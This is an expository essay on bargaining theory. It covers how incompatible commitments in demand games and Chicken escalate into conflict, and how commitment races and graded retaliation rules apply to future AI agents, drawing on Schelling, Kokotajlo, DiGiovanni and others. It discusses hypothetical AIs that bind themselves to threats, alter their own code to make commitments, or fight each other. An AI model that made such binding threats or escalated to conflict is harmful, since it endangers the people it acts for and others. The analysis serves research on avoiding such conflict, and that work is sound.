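# Overlapping commitments between agents: how small incompatibilities escalate into conflict, and which commitment rules limit the damage

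## Two demands that add up to more than the whole

Bargaining theory studies how agents divide something they all want when they would all rather reach some agreement than none. The agents may be a buyer and a seller, a union and a firm, two governments, or two AI systems acting for different owners. In any of these cases, if each side binds itself to a claim before it knows the other's, the two can fail to agree because their claims may add up to more than there is to divide.

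If two agents are dividing a pie and each insists on 49%, both can have what they want, with 2% left over. If each insists on 51%, the claims total 102%, which is 2 points more than there is. The excess is 20 points if each insists on 60%, or if one insists on 50% and the other on 70%. How much harm follows depends on what each agent has bound itself to do if the claims clash, not just on the size of the excess. Agents who are 2 points apart might split the difference, or they might fight until none of the pie is left.

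### Commitment, demand, overlap and shortfall

The modern account of self-binding comes from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In one of its examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher doesn't prove it, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. He will therefore refuse to pay more than $16,000, and the seller must either accept that or not sell to him.

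A commitment is such a step: it binds an agent's later behaviour. It is credible if others can see that it will hold. If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. Schelling also pointed out that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, in which case it never bound the buyer. People mostly rely on imperfect devices like this one, on their reputations, or on instructions from a board of directors that will not meet again for months. AI systems may have better ones. The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents whose binding instructions others can audit.

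An agent's demand is the share of the contested resource that it has committed itself to obtaining, and the overlap is the amount by which two demands together exceed the whole. Suppose that the seller in the house sale would accept anything above $15,000 and the buyer would pay up to $20,000, so they have $5,000 of gains to divide. A buyer who has committed to paying no more than $16,000 is demanding $4,000 of those gains, or 80%. In Schelling's variation on the example, the two bargain by letter, so each commitment takes effect when it is signed but reaches the other side later. If the seller signs a commitment to accept at least $19,000 before the buyer's letter arrives, the seller has also demanded 80%. The overlap is 60 percentage points and there is no sale, although any price between $15,000 and $20,000 would have left both better off.

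An agent's shortfall is its demand minus the share it gets. The buyer and seller here each demand 80% and get nothing, so each has a shortfall of 80 points. If two agents each demand 51% and get 50%, each has a shortfall of one point.

### The Nash demand game

The simplest model of clashing demands is the Nash demand game. Two players name their demands at the same time. If the demands fit within the whole, each player receives what it asked for. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The game grew out of a larger project in which the mathematician John Nash tried to derive the outcome of a negotiation in two ways, from axioms that a solution ought to satisfy and from a model of the negotiation process (*Two-Person Cooperative Games*, 1950).

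A player's best demand depends on what it expects the other to demand. Against a demand of 40, the best reply is 60. Asking for 61 would bring the total to 101 and leave both with nothing, and asking for 59 would give up a point. Against a demand of 60, the best reply is 40. The pair 60 and 40 is therefore an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. By the same reasoning, every division that uses up the whole pie is an equilibrium, including 50 and 50, 70 and 30, and 99 and 1. *Divide-the-Dollar Game Revisited* (Anbarci, 2001) calls this a major setback of the game. The pair in which both players demand everything is also an equilibrium, since a player whose opponent demands everything gets nothing whatever it asks for.

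The pair 51 and 51 is not an equilibrium, because each player receives nothing and would have asked for 49 had it known the other's demand. This does not make either demand irrational. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gave the basic reason for expecting equilibria, which is that if all the players believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one of them would prefer to depart from it. This argument is powerful when a game has only one equilibrium, but players cannot use it to work out which equilibrium to expect when there are dozens. Each player may therefore expect the other to ask for 49, and so ask for 51.

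Players often rely on something outside the game to settle on an equilibrium. Schelling called this a focal point, and Myerson describes it as anything in a game's environment or history that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium, so that they expect it and therefore play it. When two similar claimants divide a pie, the even split is the obvious candidate. If the claimants differ in strength or need, there may be two obvious candidates a few percentage points apart, and each claimant may settle on the one that favours it.

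Nash tried to narrow the choice of equilibrium mathematically. He changed the game so that demands adding up to slightly more than the whole still had some chance of success, then asked which equilibrium would survive as that chance shrank to zero. He argued that it was the one that maximises the product of the two players' gains, which for a simple pie is a 50-50 split. A result like this guides a player only if the other player accepts it too. According to Myerson, Schelling responded to a later and more ambitious theory of equilibrium selection by saying that any theorist could regard his own selection rule as self-enforcing once everybody had accepted it.

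### Chicken

The game of Chicken reduces the choice to two options. Two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. Dividing the pie has the same structure when each agent can either insist on 60% or give way, with an even split if both give way. In the table, agent 1's share comes first.

| | Agent 2 insists on 60 | Agent 2 gives way |
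|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 insists on 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Agent 1 gives way** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Leaving aside randomized strategies, there are two equilibria. In both, one agent insists and the other gives way, and each agent prefers to be the one that insists. If agent 1 shows that it can no longer give way, agent 2 does best to take its 40. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) illustrates this with a driver who throws out the steering wheel. If both drivers do this at once, they crash. The advantage of committing first creates a commitment race, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done.

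The numbers in the table show how two sensible agents can arrive at the worst cell. Suppose each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will insist. Insisting then brings 54 points on average (60 points nine times out of ten), and giving way brings 49. So both insist and get nothing, although each made the better choice given what it believed. With these payoffs, insisting is the better choice whenever an agent thinks the chance that the other will insist is below 20%.

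Players can clash even when their expectations about each other are correct. Myerson analyses a game similar to Chicken in which two players decide whether to claim an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if both claim it. If they share an understanding of who owns the asset, the owner claims it, the other defers, and neither loses anything. Without that understanding, each player claims with 99% probability in the symmetric equilibrium. They then clash about 98% of the time, and each has an expected gain of zero.

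### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

After a clash, both sides can usually name a division they would have preferred. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) defines conflict as costly when all the agents involved prefer some other outcome to the one they got. If the agents can foresee this, it is hard to explain why they would ever fight. Powell notes that political scientists treat war as an "inefficiency puzzle", and compares it to an older paradox about strikes raised by the economist John Hicks. A firm and a union that settle after a long strike could have signed the same contract on the first day and avoided losing wages and output.

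*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard statement of the problem for war. As an illustration, suppose that two states dispute a territory worth 100, that each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and that the war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side on average, so any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both. Fearon objects that many explanations of war show only why war might look better than surrender, and leave out the main thing, which is what kept the two states from finding a division between 40 and 60. His argument requires only that fighting has some cost, however small, and that the states do not enjoy fighting for its own sake.

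Fearon found two answers convincing. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them to get a better deal. The other is inability to commit. Both sides prefer some deal to war, but at least one would have reason to break it later. Fearon also allowed that some issues might be impossible to divide, but thought this less persuasive because states can usually add side payments or link the dispute to another issue.

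Clifton adds miscoordination, in which agents fail to converge on an available peaceful outcome. Incompatible commitments are the central example. Agents who know everything about each other's strength and can keep their promises may still commit to demands that cannot both be met, because neither knows what the other will demand.

This problem deserves separate treatment because remedies for the other two do not remove it. Clifton suggests that artificial general intelligences (AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level) might let one another inspect copies of themselves. That could reveal a good deal of private information and reassure each side that the other will keep to a treaty. Inspection does not help two agents that must commit before either has anything to inspect, and Clifton warns that a greater ability to make commitments could make such clashes more likely.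 The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the 60% and discover afterwards that their demands total 120%.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) isolates this problem by assuming that every commitment is fully credible and that no agent has private information. Agents can still commit to incompatible demands because the model does not assume that they have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments or that they reach an equilibrium. This seems the right starting point for studying overlaps, because the agents in the demand game would not have chosen 51 and 51 if they had correctly predicted each other's demands.

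### All-or-nothing rules and graded rules

A commitment to a demand usually also fixes what the agent will do if the demand is not met. Under an all-or-nothing rule, any overlap between demands, however small, leads to full conflict. In the Nash demand game, two players who each demand 51 out of 100 get nothing, just as they would if each demanded 100. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each modify themselves to punish bullies heavily, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying and what counts as a reasonable request. Many years later they meet, and end up in all-out war.

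Under a graded rule, the damage rises with the size of the overlap. The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) gives an example in which two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each has committed to cut the other back to 49% and then to destroy a little more, in proportion to its own shortfall. Both end up with 47%, which is 3 points less than an even split. Under an all-or-nothing rule, each would have lost 50 points. The essay compares this to a version of Chicken in which drivers can swerve by degrees, so two drivers who each swerve slightly too little have a minor collision. The size of the agents' losses depends on the rate at which they retaliate.

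Gentler rules can encourage larger demands. In the Nash demand game, the fear of ending up with nothing keeps demands down, so an agent with less to fear may ask for more. The same essay considers an agent that cuts the other side back to 49% and does nothing further. Its opponent can then demand 70% without risk. At worst the opponent gets 49%, as much as a smaller demand would have secured against this agent, and if it meets someone who asks for only 30%, it keeps the full 70%.

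Rules designed to favour the more modest player can also misfire. *Punishing greediness in Divide-the-dollar games* (Rachmilevitch, 2016) examines a modified demand game by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor. When both players demand nearly the whole dollar, the one who demands slightly less receives nearly all of it, so a player who demands 98 cents against 99 would get almost everything despite showing little restraint.

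Anyone choosing between such rules therefore needs to know when a small overlap causes a large loss, and whether a rule can prevent that loss without rewarding greed.

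## Why agents bind themselves before they know the other's demand

An agent that waits to hear the other's demand can always avoid an overlap by asking for whatever is left. But there might not be much left, so each agent would rather commit first and let the other take the remainder.

### The commitment race

Kokotajlo makes this argument in *The Commitment Races problem* for agents he calls consequentialists. They choose actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how the choice arose. A consequentialist that receives a threat weighs what it would lose by giving in against the harm threatened, and doesn't hold the threat against whoever made it.

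Such agents give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would leave them worse off. They also threaten others whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, so Kokotajlo calls them both cowards and bullies. When two of them meet, the one that has committed can dictate terms to the one that hasn't. Both can foresee this, so each tries to commit first.

In ordinary life, concern for reputation discourages people from giving in to threats. Even a consequentialist child will refuse to hand over lunch money if paying once would attract more bullying later. Kokotajlo thinks this concern is usually enough to prevent giving in, but that it can fail when the stakes are high enough or when reputation matters little. Repeated dealing doesn't guarantee a fair result either. The folk theorem, a result about repeated games, shows that many arrangements, including very unequal ones,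 can be stable when the same players keep meeting. An early commitment can settle which of these arrangements the players end up in.

Which agent commits first depends on how much each had learned when it committed, not on the date. Suppose agent 1 commits in March and agent 2 in June. If agent 2 hasn't heard about the March commitment by June, it has nothing to yield to, and the two might as well have committed at the same moment. If agent 1 instead predicted in March what agent 2 would demand in June, and reduced its own demand to fit, then agent 2 got its way despite committing three months later.

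Thinking can be a disadvantage for agents that can learn about each other by prediction. An agent that studies its opponent for longer may work out what the opponent will commit to, and if the agent is a consequentialist, it will then yield. But an agent that stops thinking early is more likely to commit to something foolish. According to Kokotajlo, the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing sooner.

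This is also his answer to the objection that a highly capable AI would never make such a bad commitment, since the AI might make it before becoming highly capable. He tells of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have made the threat binding.

Kokotajlo accepts that costly fights are rare among people today, but thinks AIs might be less able to avoid them. An AI might be able to make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, and to prove to others that it had done so. It might also be hard to retaliate against, and might not expect to live among other powerful agents who would exploit any sign of weakness. He doesn't think disaster is the default outcome, and he describes his claims as weakly held. His argument depends heavily on agents yielding to whatever commitments they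 learn of. If enough agents refuse to yield, committing early becomes much less attractive.

### Two ideas of a fair share

Agents can make overlapping commitments without being greedy. In Kokotajlo's example of two AGIs that punish bullies, one AGI might count any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Both are rules for finding a fair division based on what each side stands to gain. The Nash solution, which Nash argued for in the demand game, maximizes the product of the two agents' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution wastes nothing and gives both agents the same fraction of the most each could have hoped for.

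The two rules give the same split of a simple pie, but their splits can differ when the agents' needs differ. Suppose two agents are dividing 150 hours on a shared machine, and neither gets any time unless they agree. Agent 1 could use all 150 hours. Agent 2 has only 100 hours of work, so any further time is worthless to it. Each agent values every hour it can use equally.

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reason |
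|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 75 hours (50%) | 75 hours (50%) | 75 × 75 is the largest product of two numbers that add up to 150 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 90 hours (60%) | 60 hours (40%) | 90 is 60% of 150, and 60 is 60% of 100 |

Both answers are defensible. Agent 2 can say it doesn't matter that it has no use for the last 50 hours, because nobody was proposing to give it that much. Agent 1 can say that an even split gives agent 2 three quarters of what it could want and agent 1 only half.

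An agent's fair point is the division it regards as fair. If agent 1 commits to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and agent 2 to the Nash solution, they demand 60% and 50%, which overlap by 10 percentage points. Agent 1 demands 90 hours of machine time when agent 2 thinks 75 is fair, and agent 2 demands 75 when agent 1 thinks 60 is fair, so each considers the other a bully. If both have bound themselves to punish bullies heavily, they will fight over 15 hours.

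If the agents swap rules, agent 1 demands 75 hours and agent 2 demands 60, so the demands no longer overlap and 15 hours are left over. Disagreement about fairness therefore produces an overlap only if each agent holds the view that favours itself. If each agent picked one of the two rules by tossing a coin, this would happen a quarter of the time. Agents with a stake in the answer may well overlap more often. They could agree on a single rule beforehand, but in a commitment race neither wants to wait to do so.

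### Before and after the programs are known

Kokotajlo's argument is informal and easiest to picture with agents that make unconditional demands. DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining also allows conditional commitments, in which what one agent commits to depends on what the other has committed to. In the model, two AIs, Alice and Bob, each choose a program that bargains using information about the other's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept this, and otherwise insist on at least 50% and fight if Bob disagrees.

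The model has two phases, separated by a time T, the first moment when each agent knows exactly which program the other has chosen. After T, the agents bargain according to their programs. Each reports its demand and what it will do if there is no deal, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If they lock in incompatible demands, each does what it said it would.

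Before T, the agents can prepare, for example by thinking through more strategies or developing better ways to prove their commitments to others. They can also commit to part of a program and leave the rest for later. Alice might promise never to accept less than 50%, or hand her remaining decisions to a successor she has designed. This gives her some of the advantage of committing early without settling everything while she knows little.

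Agents can also open or close information channels, such as a trusted server that lets each side check the other's commitments. Suppose Alice has a sophisticated program in mind but cannot yet prove to others that she will follow it. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, which is worth doing only if he expects her to hear of it and adjust. If Alice closes the channel until she is ready, she can show him that a high demand won't influence her. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because Bob may be doing the same thing, and both would then choose their programs without knowing what the other has committed to.

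Agents can also commit before knowing the other's demand without wanting to. In the case described by the Center on Long-Term Risk, where two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60%, this happens because each side needs time to verify what the other has locked in. If each AI locks in its demand at a random moment in a 24-hour day, unless it has already verified the other's, and verification takes one hour, there is about an 8% chance that both lock in before either has seen the other's demand. If verification takes six hours, the chance is about 44%. Agents in a race don't choose their moments at random, though, and if both lock in within the first hour, a one-hour delay makes the clash certain.

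The model has only two agents, so it leaves out reputation. An AI that expects to deal with many others who will hear about what it did may therefore have less reason to commit before knowing the other's demand than the model implies.

### Why looking first may not help

DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why an agent might refuse to look at the other's commitment before making its own, even though looking could prevent a clash. Suppose Alice has registered her program on a trusted server, and Bob can read it before he chooses his own. Bob might refuse to read it because Alice may have included a clause that demands more if he does. An agent that reads the other's program first probably does so to adapt to its demands, which is some evidence that it will concede to them.

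Suppose Bob expects Alice to demand 80% if he looks. By looking, he can secure 20% and avoid conflict. If he doesn't look and demands 50%, he gets 50% if Alice's program leaves him that much, and nothing otherwise. Not looking is then better on average as long as he thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the demands are compatible, so he could accept a risk of conflict of nearly 60% without making any error in his reasoning.

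The clause is risky for Alice too. Bob might read it and commit to 50% anyway, and her demand for 80% would then cause a conflict she could have avoided. DiGiovanni's argument assumes only that she might think the risk worth taking and that Bob knows this. Instead of using a program that detects whether Bob has looked, she could watch the server herself and commit to a high demand as soon as he opens the file.

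### Why backing down may not help

Bob could instead commit without looking, but to a program that backs down when there is a clash. It might start by demanding 60% and drop to 40% if that is incompatible with what Alice's program demands. This would prevent the conflict. But Alice has an incentive to write a program that demands more from any program that backs down. Against Bob's, it can demand 60% and be sure of getting it. Bob's opening demand would then gain him nothing, and if he expects this, he may prefer a program that doesn't back down.

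The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* reaches the same conclusion about an example in which each AI could commit to demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. Each might expect the other to exploit this exception by making a high demand, and therefore prefer an unconditional commitment.

### Why reasoning alike may not help

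Two agents that cannot safely look at each other might still coordinate if they think in the same way. Two copies of one program, given the same information and asked to name a demand, will make the same choice. If an agent treats its own choice as settling its copy's choice, it will see that demanding 60% means a clash and demanding 50% means a deal. Decision theories that allow this reasoning are called acausal because neither choice causally influences the other.

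But two different AIs may not be similar enough. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes sharing a decision theory from sharing a whole decision procedure. Two agents may accept the same theory as an ideal but model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts when the ideal calculation is too hard. The agents with the shared machine could agree completely about decision theory and still disagree about whether agent 2's lack of use for the last 50 hours should count against it.

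Advanced agents may not converge on the same way of bargaining, even if they plausibly would converge on the best method for many other problems, because the best way to bargain depends on who else is bargaining. An agent that has mostly met others who give in easily will have learned different habits from one that has mostly met others who refuse to yield, though both may be very capable. In a comment on the same dispute, DiGiovanni adds that when the two sides are in different positions, several divisions can each look like the obviously fair one.

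In the 2023 essay, DiGiovanni says smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and explicitly declines to claim that a clash is inevitable or that risking one is rational. Fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. But DiGiovanni worries that some AIs may have unusual values or beliefs that make risking a clash seem worthwhile to them.

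### Doubts about assuming equilibrium

Standard game theory predicts that rational players will reach an equilibrium, which would rule out overlaps like 51 and 51. DiGiovanni thinks this is a very strong assumption to make about AIs choosing programs. The range of possible programs is huge, so each agent will be unsure which one it faces. And as the trusted server case showed, an agent may have good reason not to find out, because learning enough to predict correctly could lead to an equilibrium it likes less than the gamble.

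One defence of the standard prediction is that agents might learn about each other from past behaviour, and formal results show that under some conditions rational learning leads to equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that past behaviour may be a poor guide. Alice may have seen Bob bargain many times, but over smaller stakes or where some authority kept order, and he will have revised his beliefs about others since then. It isn't clear how she should extrapolate to a single decision of enormous importance.

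Another defence is that a rational agent can predict other rational agents by asking what it would do in their place. This works only if there is just one rational choice. DiGiovanni quotes the game theorist Pearce, who wrote in 1984 that once a player has several reasonable strategies, "expectations may be mismatched". Pearce was especially interested in situations without precedent, such as a nuclear war between superpowers, where no tradition guides expectations. DiGiovanni suggests that there may be clusters of agents who reason alike, and that agents predict others in their own cluster well and those outside it poorly.

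The alternative is to treat each agent as an individual deciding under uncertainty, and to ask what it is likely to believe about the other and why. This is harder than solving for an equilibrium and gives less definite answers. It also casts some doubt on the idea of a commitment race. DiGiovanni is wary of explanations such as "Bob wants to move first" or "Bob doesn't want to be exploited", because they leave out what Bob expects to go wrong. An agent that followed such a slogan too literally might refuse to consider any offer from the other side, even one that would make a conflict less destructive for both without weakening its own demands. The argument about the server is more careful, because it assumes only that looking is some sign of a readiness to concede, not that all agents are cowards.

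### Is there any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted on LessWrong in April 2025, disputes that agents have to commit in haste. It accepts that committing before reading the other side's commitment is advantageous, but argues that an agent can take as long as it likes to do so, provided it doesn't read anything in the meantime. The post considers acausal trade between two superintelligences in distant parts of the universe, which cannot communicate and learn about each other only by simulating each other.

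In that setting, an agent has only two deadlines. It must commit before it simulates the other, and before its decision takes so much computing power that the other can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline is pressing, so each side can deliberately avoid learning the other's demand and think carefully about what a compatible demand would be before committing.

Agents face less time pressure to commit if they can choose when to learn about each other's commitments. Two superintelligences at opposite ends of the universe can perhaps do this. It may be much harder for two AIs that represent rival companies on the same planet, because the one that commits first has a strong reason to announce it. DiGiovanni's model leaves open whether an agent can force another to verify its commitments. If it can, the other agent can stay uninformed only as long as its rival allows, and the time pressure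 returns.

The 2025 post's author soon had doubts about whether the argument held even for distant superintelligences. One was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately just by thinking about the problem, and so become vulnerable to its threats. The day after posting, the author still gave the argument a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a more serious flaw.

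The flaw concerns agents that make themselves unable to back down and then issue an ultimatum. Suppose a careful agent, Carol, has committed to refusing unfair demands. She then considers an exception under which she yields to such an agent if it bound itself without knowing she would make the exception. Yielding gets her something, while refusing gets her nothing. The exception also seems harmless, since it cannot have encouraged agents who didn't know about it. If 10% of the agents she meets are of this kind and each demands 80%, the exception raises her average share by 2 percentage points.

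But every other careful agent can reason the same way. If they all add the exception, only the agents who made themselves immovable in ignorance benefit from having done so. This restarts the commitment race and rewards the agents who thought least. The author concluded that commitment races may remain a serious problem, and retreated to the narrower claim that a suitable retaliation rule can stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster. In a later comment on DiGiovanni's model, the author repeated that rule and disowned the rest of the post.

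A reader of the 2025 post offered a different reason for optimism, which doesn't depend on anyone staying uninformed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Rejecting an unfair offer from an immovable agent, or "rock", won't change that agent's behaviour, but the reader argued that the refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to become a rock, which fewer agents will make if they expect to be refused. Hiding a rock's origin wouldn't help for long, because once unfair bargainers had made most of the rocks people met, people would become suspicious of all rocks and refuse them.

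For this to work, the earlier decision has to depend on how others will respond. That is hard if the agent that bound itself was too simple to predict what a more sophisticated agent would do. The post's author first thought this impossible but later thought it might be feasible, because a complex agent's decision may rest on simpler rules that a simple agent can imagine.

DiGiovanni's 2023 essay raises a more general problem for anyone who relies on refusal. An agent that commits to accepting only fair terms is counting on others to adapt their demands to its policy, while refusing to adapt its policy to theirs in case they exploit it. The others may have reasoned the same way and committed to demanding a large share unconditionally, expecting most agents to comply. Refusal deters only agents that take it into account when choosing their demands. It seems likely to make unconditional demands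 rarer, but an agent that refuses one will still end up in conflict.

### Updateless agents

Another proposal would give agents the benefits of early commitment without the need to hurry. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose an agent learns that its opponent has committed to taking 80%. An ordinary agent would accept the remaining 20%. An updateless agent would refuse if, at the start, it would have expected a policy of refusal to discourage such demands, even though refusing now gets it nothing.

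An agent like this doesn't need to rush into particular commitments, because it can work out later what it would have committed to, even using ideas that hadn't occurred to it at the start. DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent some foolish commitments, if the agent can be updateless when it matters and can prove this to others. For example, an AGI that had committed to the Nash solution only because it had never heard of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could reconsider.

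But the proposal doesn't remove the reason for ignoring the other side's demand. Two updateless agents will each refuse to let their demand depend on the other's wherever that dependence would weaken their position. In effect, they are back in the simultaneous game of Chicken over 60% of the pie. If each started out thinking the other had a 10% chance of insisting, both will insist. An ordinary agent that heard of the other's commitment in time would give way and take 40%, but an updateless agent may still insist.

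An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and it can let its demand depend on what it learns if that looked like the best policy at the start. Which policy looked best depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and two agents may have started with different ones. Becoming updateless is itself a commitment, and DiGiovanni's model treats it as one. Kokotajlo compares it to making many commitments at once, and thinks consequentialists would have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

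In that game of Chicken, two updateless agents avoid a crash if at least one of them initially thought the other was more than 20% likely to insist. If both started with a lower estimate, they crash regardless of what they later learn about each other.

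## How often bargainers make incompatible commitments, in theory and in the laboratory

Schelling thought that the danger of simultaneous commitments would deter people from making them, but he also saw why this might not be enough. People often commit gradually, through a series of actions, neither side can tell exactly how firm the other's commitment has become, and some of what each side learns is hearsay. After a clash, both sides would like to undo their commitments, but they may fail to because different ways of undoing them lead to different divisions.

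Schelling didn't estimate how often bargainers would make incompatible commitments or how large the overlaps would be. Economists have since built models that predict both, and a few have run experiments with real money. Some of the models predict overlaps far larger than a few percentage points, but people in the main experiment mostly learned to avoid overlaps.

### When neither side knows whether its commitment will hold

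In one of Schelling's examples, union officials stir up the members before a wage negotiation, so that the officials could lose their positions if they settled for less than $2. The officials can't be sure whether the members would be furious about a settlement of $1.80 or would have lost interest by then. If management has made a similar promise to its shareholders, it faces the same uncertainty. Each side then has a reason to try to commit itself, because its own commitment may hold when the other's doesn't.

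Crawford turned this idea into a formal model in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Two players make their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. Each then decides whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other has offered.

Dutta (2011) gives a simplified version in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. Backing down costs a player more than the whole pie is worth with probability q, and nothing otherwise. A player whose cost is high always sticks to its demand, so q is in effect the probability that a commitment holds. If one player sticks and the other accepts, the first gets its demand and the other gets the rest. If both accept, each gets what the other offered plus half of whatever remains. If both stick, they reach an impasse and neither gets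 anything.

Suppose that q is 20% and that each player expects the other to demand 50 out of 100. A player who also demands 50 is sure to get it. A player who demands 60 takes a gamble:

| Whose commitment holds | Chance | What the player who demanded 60 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4% | 0 |
| Only its own | 16% | 60 |
| Only the other's | 16% | 50 |
| Neither | 64% | 55 |

Demanding 60 brings the player 52.8 points on average, more than a demand of 50 would, so two demands of 50 are not an equilibrium. Demanding 51 brings only 48.5 points on average, because the 4% chance of losing everything lowers the average by 2 points and the higher demand adds only about half a point. With these numbers, the player has to demand more than about 54 to do better than by demanding 50.

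Dutta proves that if q is below 50%, at least one player in any pair of compatible demands will want to deviate in this way, so every equilibrium has some chance of impasse. For any q, there is also an equilibrium in which each player demands (1 + q)/2 of the pie. These demands overlap by q, and the chance of impasse is q².

| Chance that a commitment holds (q) | Each player's demand | Overlap | Chance of impasse |
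|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 2 points | 0.04% |
| 20% | 60% | 20 points | 4% |
| 50% | 75% | 50 points | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 90 points | 81% |

When q is 20%, each player demands 60 and gets 48 on average. Both would prefer an even split, but neither can bring it about alone. A player can demand at most 40 without causing an overlap, which is less than the 48 it already gets. Demanding more than 60 doesn't help either, because the other player would then get so little by backing down that it would stick to its demand even when backing down carried no penalty.

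In this equilibrium, impasses are rare when the overlap between demands is small. Players demand 51 each only if commitments almost never hold, and these demands lead to an impasse about once in 2,500 bargains. Impasses become common only when commitments are firm, and the players then demand nearly everything. However, Crawford found that equilibria without disagreement typically exist when q is high, so firm commitments also make it easier to avoid a clash.

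### Demanding everything

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, each agent can either commit to a demand, at a small cost, or wait. A commitment succeeds with probability q, whatever the size of the demand. If it fails, the agent is free to accept what is left. For simplicity, suppose two uncommitted agents split the pie evenly.

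Their argument relies on strict dominance, so it doesn't require the agents to predict each other's demands correctly and is less vulnerable to doubts about assuming equilibrium. A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy does better whatever the other agent does, so a rational agent never uses it. Agents who know each other to be rational can rule out the dominated strategies, then any others that become dominated in the smaller game that remains.

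They start with demands of 50 or less, which are worse than waiting. An agent that waits gets 50 if its opponent is uncommitted. It gets whatever is left if its opponent is committed, which is at least as much as such a demand would have secured. It also avoids the cost of committing.

With those demands gone, any two commitments are incompatible, so an agent can no longer reduce its risk by asking for less. If it demands 60 instead of 100, it still gets nothing against a committed opponent, and it gets 40 points less against an uncommitted one. An agent that commits should therefore demand everything. This conclusion depends on the all-or-nothing rule. If the damage rose with the size of the overlap, demanding 60 could be safer than demanding 100.

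Each agent now has two options left. The table shows their average shares when q is 90%, before subtracting the cost of committing, with agent 1's share first.

| | Agent 2 demands everything | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 demands everything** | 9.5, 9.5 | 95, 5 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 5, 95 | 50, 50 |

Agent 1 does better by committing to demand the whole pie, whatever agent 2 does, as long as committing lowers its payoff by less than 4.5 points. The same is true of agent 2, so both try to commit to the whole pie. In 81% of cases both succeed and get nothing. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of conflict is q².

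This game is worse than Chicken, where an agent that is sure the other will insist does best to give way. Here an agent should still demand everything, because the other's commitment has a 10% chance of failing, and the agent wants to be committed if that happens. Both agents average 9.5 points, when they could have had 50 each by waiting.

If commitments never fail, this last reason disappears. An agent facing a demand for everything gets nothing whether it commits or waits, and waiting saves the cost of committing. The game then has three possible outcomes: agent 1 takes everything, agent 2 takes everything, or each commits at random with a high probability. If committing costs 1 point, each agent in the third outcome commits 98% of the time. They clash in 96% of cases, and each gains only 1 point on average. An earlier paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007),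 concluded that the only alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship, in which one side has authority over the other.

When commitments have a 99% chance of holding (q = 99%), demanding everything dominates waiting only if a commitment costs less than about half a point. Both agents then demand everything, and the chance of conflict is 98%. If commitments cost more, one agent may do better to wait.

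In all these cases, the two demands overlap by 100 points when they clash. The model gives no reason to expect demands of 51 and 51. Someone who thinks small overlaps are the main danger must therefore think agents are more modest than those in the model, perhaps because they care about fairness or expect large demands to meet more resistance.

### When larger demands meet more resistance

Dutta objects to assuming that a commitment is equally likely to hold however much the agent would give up by keeping it. A union official might back down and accept some anger from members in return for a deal that gives the union 45% of what is available. Backing down to an employer who demands everything would bring the same anger but no worthwhile deal. So the more an agent demands, the less likely the other side is to back down. In Dutta's model, as in Crawford's, an agent sticks to its demand only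 if that is its best choice at the time.

Dutta also considers cases in which both sides make their demands and then learn how much the other would lose by backing down. One example is the dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. At the outset, nobody could tell which side the public would support. Hazare turned out to have enormous support, so he would have lost a lot of credibility by backing down. The government had less to lose and eventually backed down.

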